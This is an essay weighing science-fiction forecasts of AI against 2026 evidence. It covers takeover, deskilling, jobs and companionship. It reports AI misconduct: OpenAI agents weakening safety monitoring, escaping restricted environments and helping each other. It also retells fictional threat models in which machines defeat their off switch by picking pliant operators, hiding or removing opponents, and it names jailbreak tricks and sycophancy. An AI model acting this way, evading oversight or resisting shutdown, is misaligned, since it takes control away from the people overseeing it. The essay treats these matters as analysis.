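Brown was an atheist who specialised in very short stories with surprise endings, and he probably meant this one partly as a joke. It still depends on four claims about how a machine would gain power:

- Power comes from joining machines together.
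- It comes at one moment.
- One machine holds all of it.
- The off switch fails.

Brown's machines could already answer difficult questions before anyone joined them, so connecting AI systems to each other is a fairer test of the first claim than the internet, which has connected billions of computers without producing a god. Developers connect AI systems whenever they set several agents to work on one job. The agents can get more done together, but they work much like colleagues who send each other messages, and nobody has found that connecting them produces a new kind of mind.

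Brown came closer with the idea of putting everyone's knowledge into one machine. Large language models already draw on much of what people have written, and developers link many thousands of chips to train them. Brown was therefore right that pooling knowledge and hardware makes a more capable machine, although developers gathered the knowledge by collecting text rather than by connecting existing machines.

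The second claim has so far been wrong about how machine intelligence arrives. The technology has come through a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and in 2026 rival companies have been releasing new ones within weeks of each other.

The rivalry also counts against the third claim, since a godlike machine shouldn't have competitors. But Brown claimed only that one machine would hold all the power once people had connected every computer, and nobody has done that.

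The off switch in Brown's story is harder to judge as a forecast because he doesn't explain how the computer came to control lightning. Explaining it would ruin the ending. Two scientists who discussed switching machines off did not mention lightning.

### Turing and Good on the off switch

In a BBC radio talk on May 15, 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?", Turing asked where people would be if a machine could think more intelligently than they do. Even if people could keep the machine subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought humanity would feel greatly humbled. He compared this to the possibility of pigs or rats overtaking people, which nobody worries about because those animals have not been getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer and would almost certainly come within a thousand years, if it came at all.

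So Turing did not claim that the switch would fail, but in another lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he expected machines to take control at some stage. He argued that they would soon outstrip people because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. These are reasons to expect machines to become cleverer than people, but Turing did not explain how a clever machine would get anyone to obey it.

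I. J. Good supplied an explanation in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the passage, in which an ultraintelligent machine deals with the people who might switch it off:

1. It recommends who should operate it. It picks older men who won't worry about losing their jobs, and suggests paying them well.
2. It replaces those operators with robots.
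3. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks".
4. If necessary, it has them imprisoned or executed.

The machine begins by only giving advice. It needs no force until the last step, and by then it has people or robots to use force for it. Good concluded that people should watch a machine's motivation, as they should a politician's.

The obvious defence is never to take a machine's advice about who supervises it. This is harder than it sounds, because a machine's advice on budgets or hiring could affect its supervision without mentioning supervision at all.

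Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* objects to the word "docile" as reminiscent of men who thought educated women would be a dangerous challenge. This could be a serious objection to controlling machines if they turn out to have interests of their own, but it has no bearing on whether the control would work.

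In 2026 companies can still shut down the models they run. The two OpenAI agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring came closest to interfering with this, because people need to see what an agent is doing to know when to stop it. Some companies also publish their models for anyone to download, so nobody could switch off every copy, even if the models did nothing to prevent it. Neither Brown nor Good mentioned this more ordinary difficulty. It is still not known whether a machine could defeat a determined attempt to turn it off.

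### "The Last Evolution" and self-improvement

In Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), machines become enormously more powerful within days by designing their own successors. The story takes place in the twenty-sixth century. Machines do all the work, and the human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to two million. Then aliens called the Outsiders attack with rays that kill every living thing but don't harm machines. The machines try to save humanity:

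1. They put all their scientific knowledge into a new brain, F-1, which takes a day to build.
2. F-1 needs a new source of energy. Roal, a human scientist, has a hunch about the hydrogen atom, and F-1 uses it to build F-2, burning out its own generators in the process. F-2 decides that F-1 isn't worth repairing and dissolves it.
3. F-2 finds a way to use the aliens' own death ray against them, and designs a machine to command the defence. The Outsiders still kill everyone on Earth except Roal and his colleague Trest.
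4. F-2 builds a power plant nearly 500 feet high and uses it to create a sphere of pure force. The sphere declares that it can exist alone and attacks F-2, which destroys it with a beam from the power plant.
5. F-2 makes a second sphere. This one is friendly, and so powerful that it sends the Outsiders home without killing any of them.

Humanity dies out, and the machines inherit the solar system without taking it from anyone. Roal thinks this is for the best, because people were parasites who would have held the machines back.

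The hostile sphere appears for only a few lines, but it raises a problem that affects any self-improving machine. F-2 can't be sure that a more capable successor will share its aims, just as people can't be sure that F-2 shares theirs. F-2 survives because it kept control of a separate machine that was stronger than the new one. Campbell wrote this scene, in which something like an off switch works, twenty-two years before Brown's story about a switch that fails.

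Real machines now do some of the work of improving machines. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026.

This is far short of Campbell's pace. Suppose that AI does 26% of the research instantly, while the rest takes as long as it used to. A project that once took 100 days would then take 74, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To do a year's work in a day on the same assumption, AI would have to take over about 99.7% of it, because the part left to people would have to fit into that day. The calculation is crude, since AI may also speed up the work that people lead.

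Inventing a better way to train a model is a harder part of the job. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that two models had failed to match a training method people had recently devised.

Campbell also left the original ideas to people. His machines always reach the right conclusion by steady steps, while people get there faster by leaps they can't explain. F-1 needs Roal's hunch before it can build F-2. Perhaps Campbell was flattering his readers, and a single test is weak evidence for a lasting difference.

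Campbell correctly predicted that machines would help to design better machines, but so far progress has been slower than he imagined. This is partly because his F-2 can make whatever it needs out of air and rock, whereas Anthropic and Google have to wait for chips, buildings and electricity. It is still unclear whether self-improvement will ever become fast enough for machines to surpass people within a few days.

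### An arms race and a program in hiding

In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), a frightened government gives the machine its power. The President of the United States of North America gives control of the country's nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains. He makes the decision irreversible because he thinks an unemotional machine that nobody can tamper with will keep the world safe.

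Colossus soon discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks to be connected to it. The two exchange scientific theories too fast for anyone to follow, and the worried governments cut the link. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to shoot down the incoming one until the governments restore the link. They give in, but thousands of people still die. Later the scientists secretly try to disable the missiles during routine maintenance, but Colossus notices and fires a missile at Los Angeles.

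There is no off switch to fail in this story because the builders deliberately left it out. An enemy could have used one.

The orders given to the computer in the 1970 film version of *Colossus* are enough to explain what it does. In a line quoted by Strange Horizons, the computer points out that its purpose was to prevent war and that it has now done so. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the film, however, says that the computer "develops ambitions of its own".

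Cade expected nations run by such machines to dominate the rest, so he thought that governments would have little choice but to agree to this arrangement. In the passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he also ruled out a compromise, because a machine given only some of the information would make worse decisions and one given all of it would in effect be running the country.

The race in 2026 is at least as much between companies as between governments, and so far the companies have mostly competed for customers. They also face the pressure Cade described, because an agent with access to more of a company's files and tools is more useful, and a cautious company may fall behind a less cautious rival. But rival companies' systems have not merged in anything like the way Colossus and Guardian did. The novel's central claim, about missiles, is still untested.

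In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program gains power without anyone putting it in charge. Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes it to break into other computers over telephone lines, copy itself and learn from its failures. He adds instructions to avoid detection, then loses his nerve and sends a command to kill it. The program stops responding, so he assumes it is dead. Three years later it contacts him at work in fluent English and reports that it has taken over about 20,000 large computers.

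This off switch fails because the program has learned to hide. P-1's motives come from Burgess's original instructions to find more computers and avoid detection, which gradually begin to work like hunger and fear. P-1 still needs people, and it gives Burgess money to develop a new kind of memory large enough to hold the whole program in one place.

The idea of a self-copying program predates 1977. In 1971 the American programmer Bob Thomas wrote Creeper, which moved between computers on an early network, and a later version copied itself. Ryan added the forecast that an intelligent program could spread this way without anyone noticing.

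P-1's 20,000 computers had about 5.8 gigabytes of memory between them, less than many phones have today. The leading models of 2026 need far more and run on expensive specialised chips that their owners watch closely, so they would have a harder time spreading unnoticed through ordinary computers. P-1 had a similar problem, which is why it wanted the new memory.

OpenAI's agents have escaped from restricted environments and broken into other systems, but the published reports describe them working on assigned tasks, not secretly accumulating power. Ryan's forecast remains unresolved. There is no sign of a real P-1, but a program that hid well would leave few signs, so its apparent absence is weaker evidence than the apparent absence of Brown's machine would be.

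### Asimov's Machines and the argument of November 2026

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), war has ended by 2052 and four computers called the Machines manage the world's economy, one for each region. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small errors. According to LitCharts' *I, Robot*, a canal in Mexico is two months behind schedule, the mercury mines at Almaden are not producing enough, and a food plant is laying people off. The Machines are supposed to correct their own mistakes, and they have become too complex for anyone to check.

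Byerley finds that the people involved have links to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He assumes they have been disobeying the Machines' instructions, and plans to ban the Society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them, so they have been quietly depriving their opponents of jobs and influence. They still follow the First Law, but they now apply it to humanity as a whole and will do a little harm to individuals.

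Twenty years before Good made his off-switch argument, in which a machine chooses friendly operators, Asimov had written a nonviolent version in which the Machines remove unfriendly ones.

This works partly because the Machine hardly needs any formal power over officials who believe it. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, was blamed for a cave-in. He insisted that the Machine had given him different figures the first time, but the regional co-ordinator believed the Machine.

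Calvin's explanation horrifies Byerley, but she thinks it may be wonderful, because people will no longer have to fight each other. Asimov may have shared some of her enthusiasm. Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, connects the story with the founding of the United Nations and finds that Asimov favored central government throughout his work. In 1987 Asimov wrote that, since someone was going to govern him, he preferred the "distant bureaucrat" to "the neighborhood bully". The happy ending therefore looks more like something Asimov hoped for in 1950 than a forecast. Stanisław Lem, who disliked most robot stories, praised this one's central theme as valuable for thinking about the future.

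One forecast in science fiction is that people will willingly give machines power because the machines do useful work, and will lose track of how much they have given away. The first half fits 2026 well. People who wanted a job done gave AI systems most of their access to files, money and computer networks, though OpenAI's agents also took some access that nobody had offered. Anthropic also willingly let Claude lead part of its research. The second half is less certain, because Anthropic has at least tried to estimate how large that part is.

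People have also begun to argue openly about how much power to give machines. On November 25, 2026, in "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favor of keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

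Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI" (November 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that letting it govern society is different from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

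Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a car, because the passenger chooses the destination and can tell whether the car has arrived. It is much less clear for Asimov's Machines. People had good reasons to give them the task of planning production. But whoever decides which mines expand and which factories close also decides who prospers, and Byerley could no longer tell whether the Machines were doing the job properly. A democratic process doesn't help much if voters and their representatives can't check the work.

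### Many machines and a proposed limit

No AI system governs a country, so the forecast of machine takeover is still unresolved. The stories have already proved wrong about how fast machines would improve and how many powerful machines there would be.

Brown allowed a few seconds for the change and Campbell a few days. Ryan's three years look more realistic, though he needed that time for his program to develop unseen. Real machines have improved in public over many years, and new versions have lately arrived every few weeks. That gives people time to react, as they did in November, but perhaps not enough to study one model properly before the next appears.

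The mistake about number is that the machines in these stories almost always end up on the same side, even when there are several of them. Asimov has four and Campbell has thousands, and the only exception is Campbell's hostile sphere, which lasts for moments. Even Colossus and Guardian, which rival superpowers built to oppose each other, become partners almost as soon as they meet. A single opponent makes a simpler plot, and there were few computers when Brown and Asimov were writing, so they had little reason to imagine anything else.

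In 2026 several companies have models of similar ability, which makes it harder for one machine to dominate. This doesn't rule out several machines taking over together, since OpenAI's agents have already helped each other on a stranger's website. Because there are several companies, none can slow the whole field by stopping alone.

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

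Such a limit needs a measurement, and they suggested using perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. If a model always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces. If the probability is always one in two, its perplexity is 2.

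Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more powerful.

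The proposal would require people to agree on safeguards before they build the machine, whereas the characters in these stories act only afterwards. Dwar Ev reaches for the switch after the machine has spoken, and the scientists in *Colossus* start sabotaging missiles after they have lost control of them. Good had early precautions in mind in 1970, when he called for an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

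## The place of machines in society

Few people will ever have a say in how far AI may exceed human ability. Most make smaller decisions about it, such as whether to write an awkward email themselves, and enough of these decisions could change a society without any machine seizing power. Four stories forecast this kind of change. E. M. Forster expected people to forget how to live without machines, Murray Leinster expected machines to give people advice they should not have, and Kurt Vonnegut expected machines to take people's jobs. In Spike Jonze's film *Her*, a man falls in love with one.

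### Forster and the loss of skill

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), everyone lives alone in identical underground rooms, where buttons bring food, music, hot baths and literature. Vashti knows several thousand people but sees them only on a screen, and she lectures on Australian music from her armchair. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, strengthens his muscles by pacing a railway platform and then climbs to the surface through an old ventilation shaft. This shocks Vashti, because the Machine's instruction book says it can't be done.

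Years later the Machine starts to break down. Sighs spoil the music, the bath water stinks, and the poetry machine's rhymes go wrong. People complain about each fault and then get used to it. When the beds fail to appear, a committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. Nobody can fix it, because nobody understands more than a small part of the Machine, which people have been serving with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". Finally the Machine stops, and they die in the dark. In John Campbell's story the machine leaves its people, but both stories depend on the claim that people who let a machine do something for them will lose the skill or the will to do it.

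The most discussed evidence for this comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that each doctor had done at least 2,000 of these examinations. Their clinics then introduced an AI system that flags adenomas on the screen, but the doctors had it only on some days. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards.

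That is a large fall, but AI may not have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other objections: the study included only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly.

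A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed thirteen doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. The experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% in the three phases. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The difference between their first and last rates almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination, since some of these doctors did very few in the last phase.

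Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and they don't necessarily conflict. When the researchers tested the Polish doctors without AI, those doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. It may also matter that AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians, so they had little reason to rely on it.

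If the effect wears off, the Polish doctors kept their skill and only used it less carefully while help was usually available. Forster's characters are much worse off, because most of them never learned to do anything for themselves. Studies of people who are still learning are therefore a better test of his forecast.

In one experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 high-school students a chatbot to use while they practised mathematics. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that students with an unrestricted chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with none, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Students with a tutoring version, which gave guidance instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as those who had no chatbot.

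*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect after about ten minutes. In the second experiment, 585 adults worked on fractions, about half of them with an AI that already had the answers. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and set three more problems. The people who had lost it solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for those who had never had it. Most of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. Those people solved 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use the AI, and nobody's pay depended on getting the problems right, so the ones who asked for answers may have cared less.

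Adults at work show a similar pattern when they try something new. Lenharo describes a trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, then took a quiz on it. Those who had used an AI assistant scored 50% on average, and the others 67%. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT for data science tasks they couldn't normally do. It helped them with the tasks, but afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without it.

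Some people do learn from the machine. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents in which those who had used AI suggestions kept some of their gains when the system went down. He thinks this may be because an agent sees how the customer reacts to each suggestion, whereas a student who copies a solution gets no practice. Another Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those trained without it, but it included only six doctors.

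Most of these studies lasted between a few minutes and a few months, whereas the decline Forster describes takes centuries. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers nearly three years of use on a commercial mathematics platform, and found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. The closest real case to Forster's may be a group of accountants, described in a 2018 study that Lenharo cites, who had relied on an automated system (not necessarily AI) for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job.

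Forster also expected people to trust the machine over their own judgement, as Vashti trusts the instruction book. An experiment with 758 knowledge workers, also described by Tsipursky, gives this some support. The researchers chose a business problem because AI would get it wrong, and people with AI were 19% less likely to find the right answer than people without it.

The forecast that people would lose skills by relying on machines has come true in a mild form, mainly for people who take complete answers from them while still learning. It doesn't always hold, as the Norwegian doctors and the support agents show. Forster's stronger claim, that a whole society would become unable to look after itself, is still unresolved.

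### Leinster's home adviser

*A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946) is a comedy about people with the same weakness. Every home has a "logic", a screen with keys that connects to the tank, a building full of recorded facts. People use their logics to make calls, watch programmes, check the weather and get their children's homework done. If someone asks for anything dangerous or indecent, a censor circuit is supposed to block the question and display "Public Policy Forbids This Service."

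A tiny manufacturing fault lets one logic, Joe, think for itself. Joe means no harm and only wants to do its job well, so it switches off the censor circuits and announces on every screen that people can now ask how to do anything. As a joke, a repairman asks how to get rid of his wife, and his logic gives him an undetectable poison. A fourteen-year-old learns to forge money. There are 54 more robberies than usual in a day. Joe treats all requests alike, so other people get a cure for drunkenness and a new way to serve leftover soup.

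The narrator, another repairman, begs a technician to shut down the tank. The technician says this would mean going back to "a kind of civilization we have forgotten how to run", because the tank does the computing for every business in the country. The narrator puts a coin in a public logic and asks where to find Joe, the faulty one. It gives him the address, and he hides Joe in his cellar.

Leinster's forecast that ordinary people would have a machine at home to answer their questions has clearly come true. More than a billion people now use AI, many of them on their phones. Joe's most devoted users are children, and this also turned out to be realistic. OPB's "Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows" (October 2026) reports a Common Sense Media survey in which nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion.

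Leinster was also right that the companies would make their machines refuse some requests. This is a more impressive forecast, because few people in 1946 would have seen why a computer needed to refuse anything. His censor circuits stand between the question and the facts, while today's developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests and often add separate programs that check the question or the answer.

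Real safeguards fail a few at a time, usually because of people, rather than all at once because of one machine, as in the story. A user may get a forbidden answer by rewording the question or pretending to need it for a novel. Anyone who downloads an open model can also train it further until it stops refusing. No known failure has removed the safeguards from every assistant, and one seems unlikely to do so while rival companies run separate systems. The Computer History Museum makes a similar point about the internet, which has no single owner who could control what people see.

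Leinster probably exaggerated what people could do with an answer, since his criminals need only read the screen. In "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave some of 153 novices AI help in a real laboratory, and it made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Handling cells and liquids takes practice that a screen can't provide. The result is only partly reassuring, because models have improved since mid-2025. Anthropic's "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" (September 2026) treated the model as reaching the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical risk, which concerns weapons that already exist. Forging a document or writing a fraudulent email also takes much less manual skill than laboratory work.

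His worst mistake was assuming that the answers would be right. The narrator says that a logic can no more make a mistake than any other computing machine can. The plot depends on this, because the poison is a threat only if it works. Real assistants make mistakes even about everyday matters. NPR's "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters" (November 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections, in which 14% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or outdated.

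Leinster correctly forecast a home adviser that refuses some requests, but he was wrong that it would be infallible. The crime wave has not happened, but he predicted it only if all the blocks disappeared, so that forecast remains open.

### Vonnegut's idle workers

Vonnegut got the idea for *Player Piano* (1952) partly from working at General Electric. In the novel, machines kept American factories running while most of the men were away fighting a third world war, and afterwards the men had no jobs to return to. A small class of engineers and managers runs everything. Nearly everyone else has to join the army or a public-works corps, where there is little to do. They have enough to eat and a house full of appliances, but they feel useless.

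Paul Proteus, a factory manager in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, once helped record the hand movements of the plant's best machinist, and the recording now runs the lathes in the machinist's place. Paul begins to doubt the system and joins a revolt. The rebels smash the machines, and then some of them start mending a soft-drink dispenser because they enjoy having something to fix.

The central forecast is that machines will leave most people without useful work. Three studies from 2026 look for early signs of this among young workers, whom employers can stop hiring without having to dismiss anyone. They appear to disagree:

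- United States: Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- France: the Banque de France (October 2026), in "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people", found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed.
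- Canada: Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" (November 2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. If a firm stops recruiting graduates but keeps its older staff for longer, its hiring of young people falls while its total headcount stays the same, so the French findings don't contradict each other. The Canadian result is harder to reconcile with the American one. If hiring also fell where AI can do little of the work, something else, such as a weak economy, probably caused at least part of the drop. AI may also have had different effects in the two countries.

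None of the three found anything like the mass idleness in *Player Piano*. This is unsurprising, because most people don't yet use AI much at work. In Gallup's "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used it at least a few times a year, and only 16% said they used it every day. Vonnegut was writing about a country in which machines already did nearly all the work, so his forecast remains open until that condition is met.

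Vonnegut may have been wrong about who would be affected first. In the novel, the machinists have lost their jobs while most engineers are still secure. In 2026, programming is one of the jobs in which AI does most, and this may have deterred many students. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% that autumn, according to Business Standard's "Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs" (October 2026). Vonnegut did foresee that engineers might eventually be replaced too. One of his characters invents a machine that can do his own job and promptly loses that job, and Paul says that after muscle work and routine work, machines might take over the real thinking.

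Vonnegut cared at least as much about people's sense of purpose as about their pay. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an experiment in which about 270 professionals did writing tasks like those in their own jobs. When they copied text from an AI, they felt nearly 20% less ownership of the work and rated it about 10% less meaningful. When they used the AI to develop their own ideas, the scores were similar to those for working alone. A short writing test can't show what years without a proper job would do to someone, but it suggests that people can mind losing the work even when the result is good, as the rebels at the drinks machine did.

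### Falling in love in *Her*

The Machine only connects Vashti to her several thousand human friends, but in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) the machine itself is the friend. Theodore Twombly, whose marriage has broken down, writes personal letters for other people for a living. He buys a new operating system that talks to him through an earpiece and calls itself Samantha. It sorts his email and makes him laugh, and they fall in love. His estranged wife is appalled, but one of his human friends has become close to an operating system too, and most people hardly seem surprised. Then Samantha tells him it is in love with 641 other people. Soon afterwards all the operating systems leave together, having outgrown human company.

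People do treat AI as a companion. 404 Media's "Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions" (November 2026) reports a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, so Leinster's forecast describes more of them than Jonze's does. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, which suggests that AI has not replaced human friends for most of those who use it as a companion.

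Young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. The study can't show that AI friendship makes people lonely, because loneliness may be what leads people to try it. Suppose, for example, that 200 out of 1,000 young people are lonely and that AI has no effect on loneliness. Half of the lonely ones use AI as a friend, and so do a quarter of the other 800. That makes 300 users, of whom 100, or 33%, are lonely. Among the 700 who don't use it, another 100, or 14%, are lonely. The users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even with no effect from AI.

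Loneliness and talking to chatbots could share a cause, such as moving to a new town. To find out whether AI friendship causes loneliness, researchers could give AI companions to some volunteers at random and compare them with the rest several months later. AI friendship might help some people and harm others. In *Her*, Theodore is lonely before he switches Samantha on, and by the end he may be slightly better at talking to other people.

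The film correctly forecast that people would become attached to a talking machine, although using AI as a companion can mean much less than falling in love with it. Nobody knows whether such relationships will become as unremarkable as they are in the film, or whether a machine could love anyone back. There is no agreed way to test whether a machine can love.

Real AI companions also disappear, but for more ordinary reasons than Samantha does in the film *Her*. In August 2025, OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it released a new one. Some users had grown fond of GPT-4o and complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

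### The missing businesses

That episode would be out of place in any of the four stories, because none of them deals much with the business of selling machine intelligence. Forster's story has one Machine and a Central Committee. Leinster's has one Logics Company, and a single national organisation runs industry in *Player Piano*. *Her* includes an advertisement for the operating system, but the firm that makes it plays almost no part in the plot.

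In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others compete for the same customers. Many people pay a monthly subscription, and some assistants carry advertising. Leinster came closest to predicting this. His public logics take coins, and Joe's announcements interrupt people trying to phone their wives, much as advertisements do. But nobody in the story makes money from keeping people at the screen.

Competition could affect all four forecasts, especially dependence. A company that charges monthly doesn't gain when its customers learn to manage without it. Bastani's students weren't harmed by a tutor that withheld solutions, but a student who wants to finish the homework can easily switch to a rival chatbot that supplies them. Companies that compete on price may also increase dependence without intending to. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment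 that people asked a simulated AI for help more often when each request cost them less, and that those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone.

Competition also has a benefit that the stories overlooked. When Forster's Machine fails, there is no alternative, and Vashti can complain only to the committee responsible for the fault. In 2026, someone whose assistant stops working can switch to another in a minute.

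The stories also missed how quickly people would adopt AI. Forster's people have lived with the Machine for so long that they have forgotten anything else, and Leinster's logics are already in every home when the story opens. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and AI passed a billion users within a few years. Such recent adoption is one reason the evidence on dependence is still thin. Hardly anyone who has had a chatbot since learning to read is older than about eleven, whereas Vashti has lived with the Machine since birth.

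## How the machines are built and what they do well

Forster hardly describes how his Machine works. Later writers said more about how people would build a thinking machine and what it would be good at, and a standard type emerged. Engineers design it, understand it and give it explicit rules, which it follows exactly. It never gets a fact or a sum wrong, but it is cold and couldn't write a decent poem. It often has a strong and nimble body. Most readers would recognise the type, though few fictional machines have all these features.

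### Asimov's robots and the order of abilities

Isaac Asimov's robots have "positronic" brains. He took the word from the positron, a particle discovered in 1932, and never explained how such a brain could work. The engineers in his stories build the Three Laws into the brain, and a robot leaves the factory ready for work. Today's developers also write rules for their models, and Anthropic has published a long constitution for Claude. But nobody knows how to build such rules directly into a large language model, and training a model to follow them doesn't always work.

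Asimov's engineers don't always understand what they have made, though. In "Liar!" (1941), a robot called Herbie can read minds because of a manufacturing error that nobody can find. Herbie tells people comforting lies because it knows the truth would hurt them. Real models also tend to tell people what they want to hear, but they do so because developers reward the answers people prefer, and people often prefer flattering ones.

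"Robbie" (1940) was the first of Asimov's robot stories. In the version he collected in *I, Robot* (1950), it takes place in 1998. Robbie is nursemaid to a girl called Gloria. It plays hide-and-seek with her and loves to hear the story of Cinderella, but it can't speak. Gloria's mother sends Robbie away. While looking for it, Gloria finds a talking robot in a museum, a huge, immobile showpiece. That robot burns out when she mentions "a robot like you", because it can't cope with the idea that there are others. Later Robbie snatches Gloria from the path of a tractor. In the book, the first robots that can both move about and talk appear in 2002.

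Asimov expected engineers to master running, catching and minding a child before conversation, but they mastered conversation first. In 2026 anyone can have a conversation with a phone, but no company sells a robot that parents could leave in charge of an eight-year-old. Hans Moravec suggested a reason in 1988. Seeing and moving feel easy to people because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect them, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. The supply of training examples probably matters too, since people have written down an enormous amount of language but have kept no comparable record of hand movements.

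The films were even more optimistic about bodies. *Blade Runner* (1982), set in 2019, has androids so lifelike that detectives need a special test to identify them. *Get a reality check on 'Blade Runner' and other AI visions* (Boyle, 2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who sees "absolutely no reason to believe" that such a future is even possible. She may be going too far, but such androids certainly did not exist by 2019.

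### Machines that learn

Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001* predicted how engineers would build an intelligent machine much better than Asimov did. In a passage quoted in *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (Dr. Dobb's, 2001), scientists of the 1980s could generate neural networks automatically and grow an artificial brain, much as a human brain develops. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strength of the connections during training. Clarke credited the discovery to Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, and added that the details of such a brain would be far too complex for anyone to understand. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020) quotes another passage, in which HAL learned perfect English during "the fleeting weeks of his electronic childhood".

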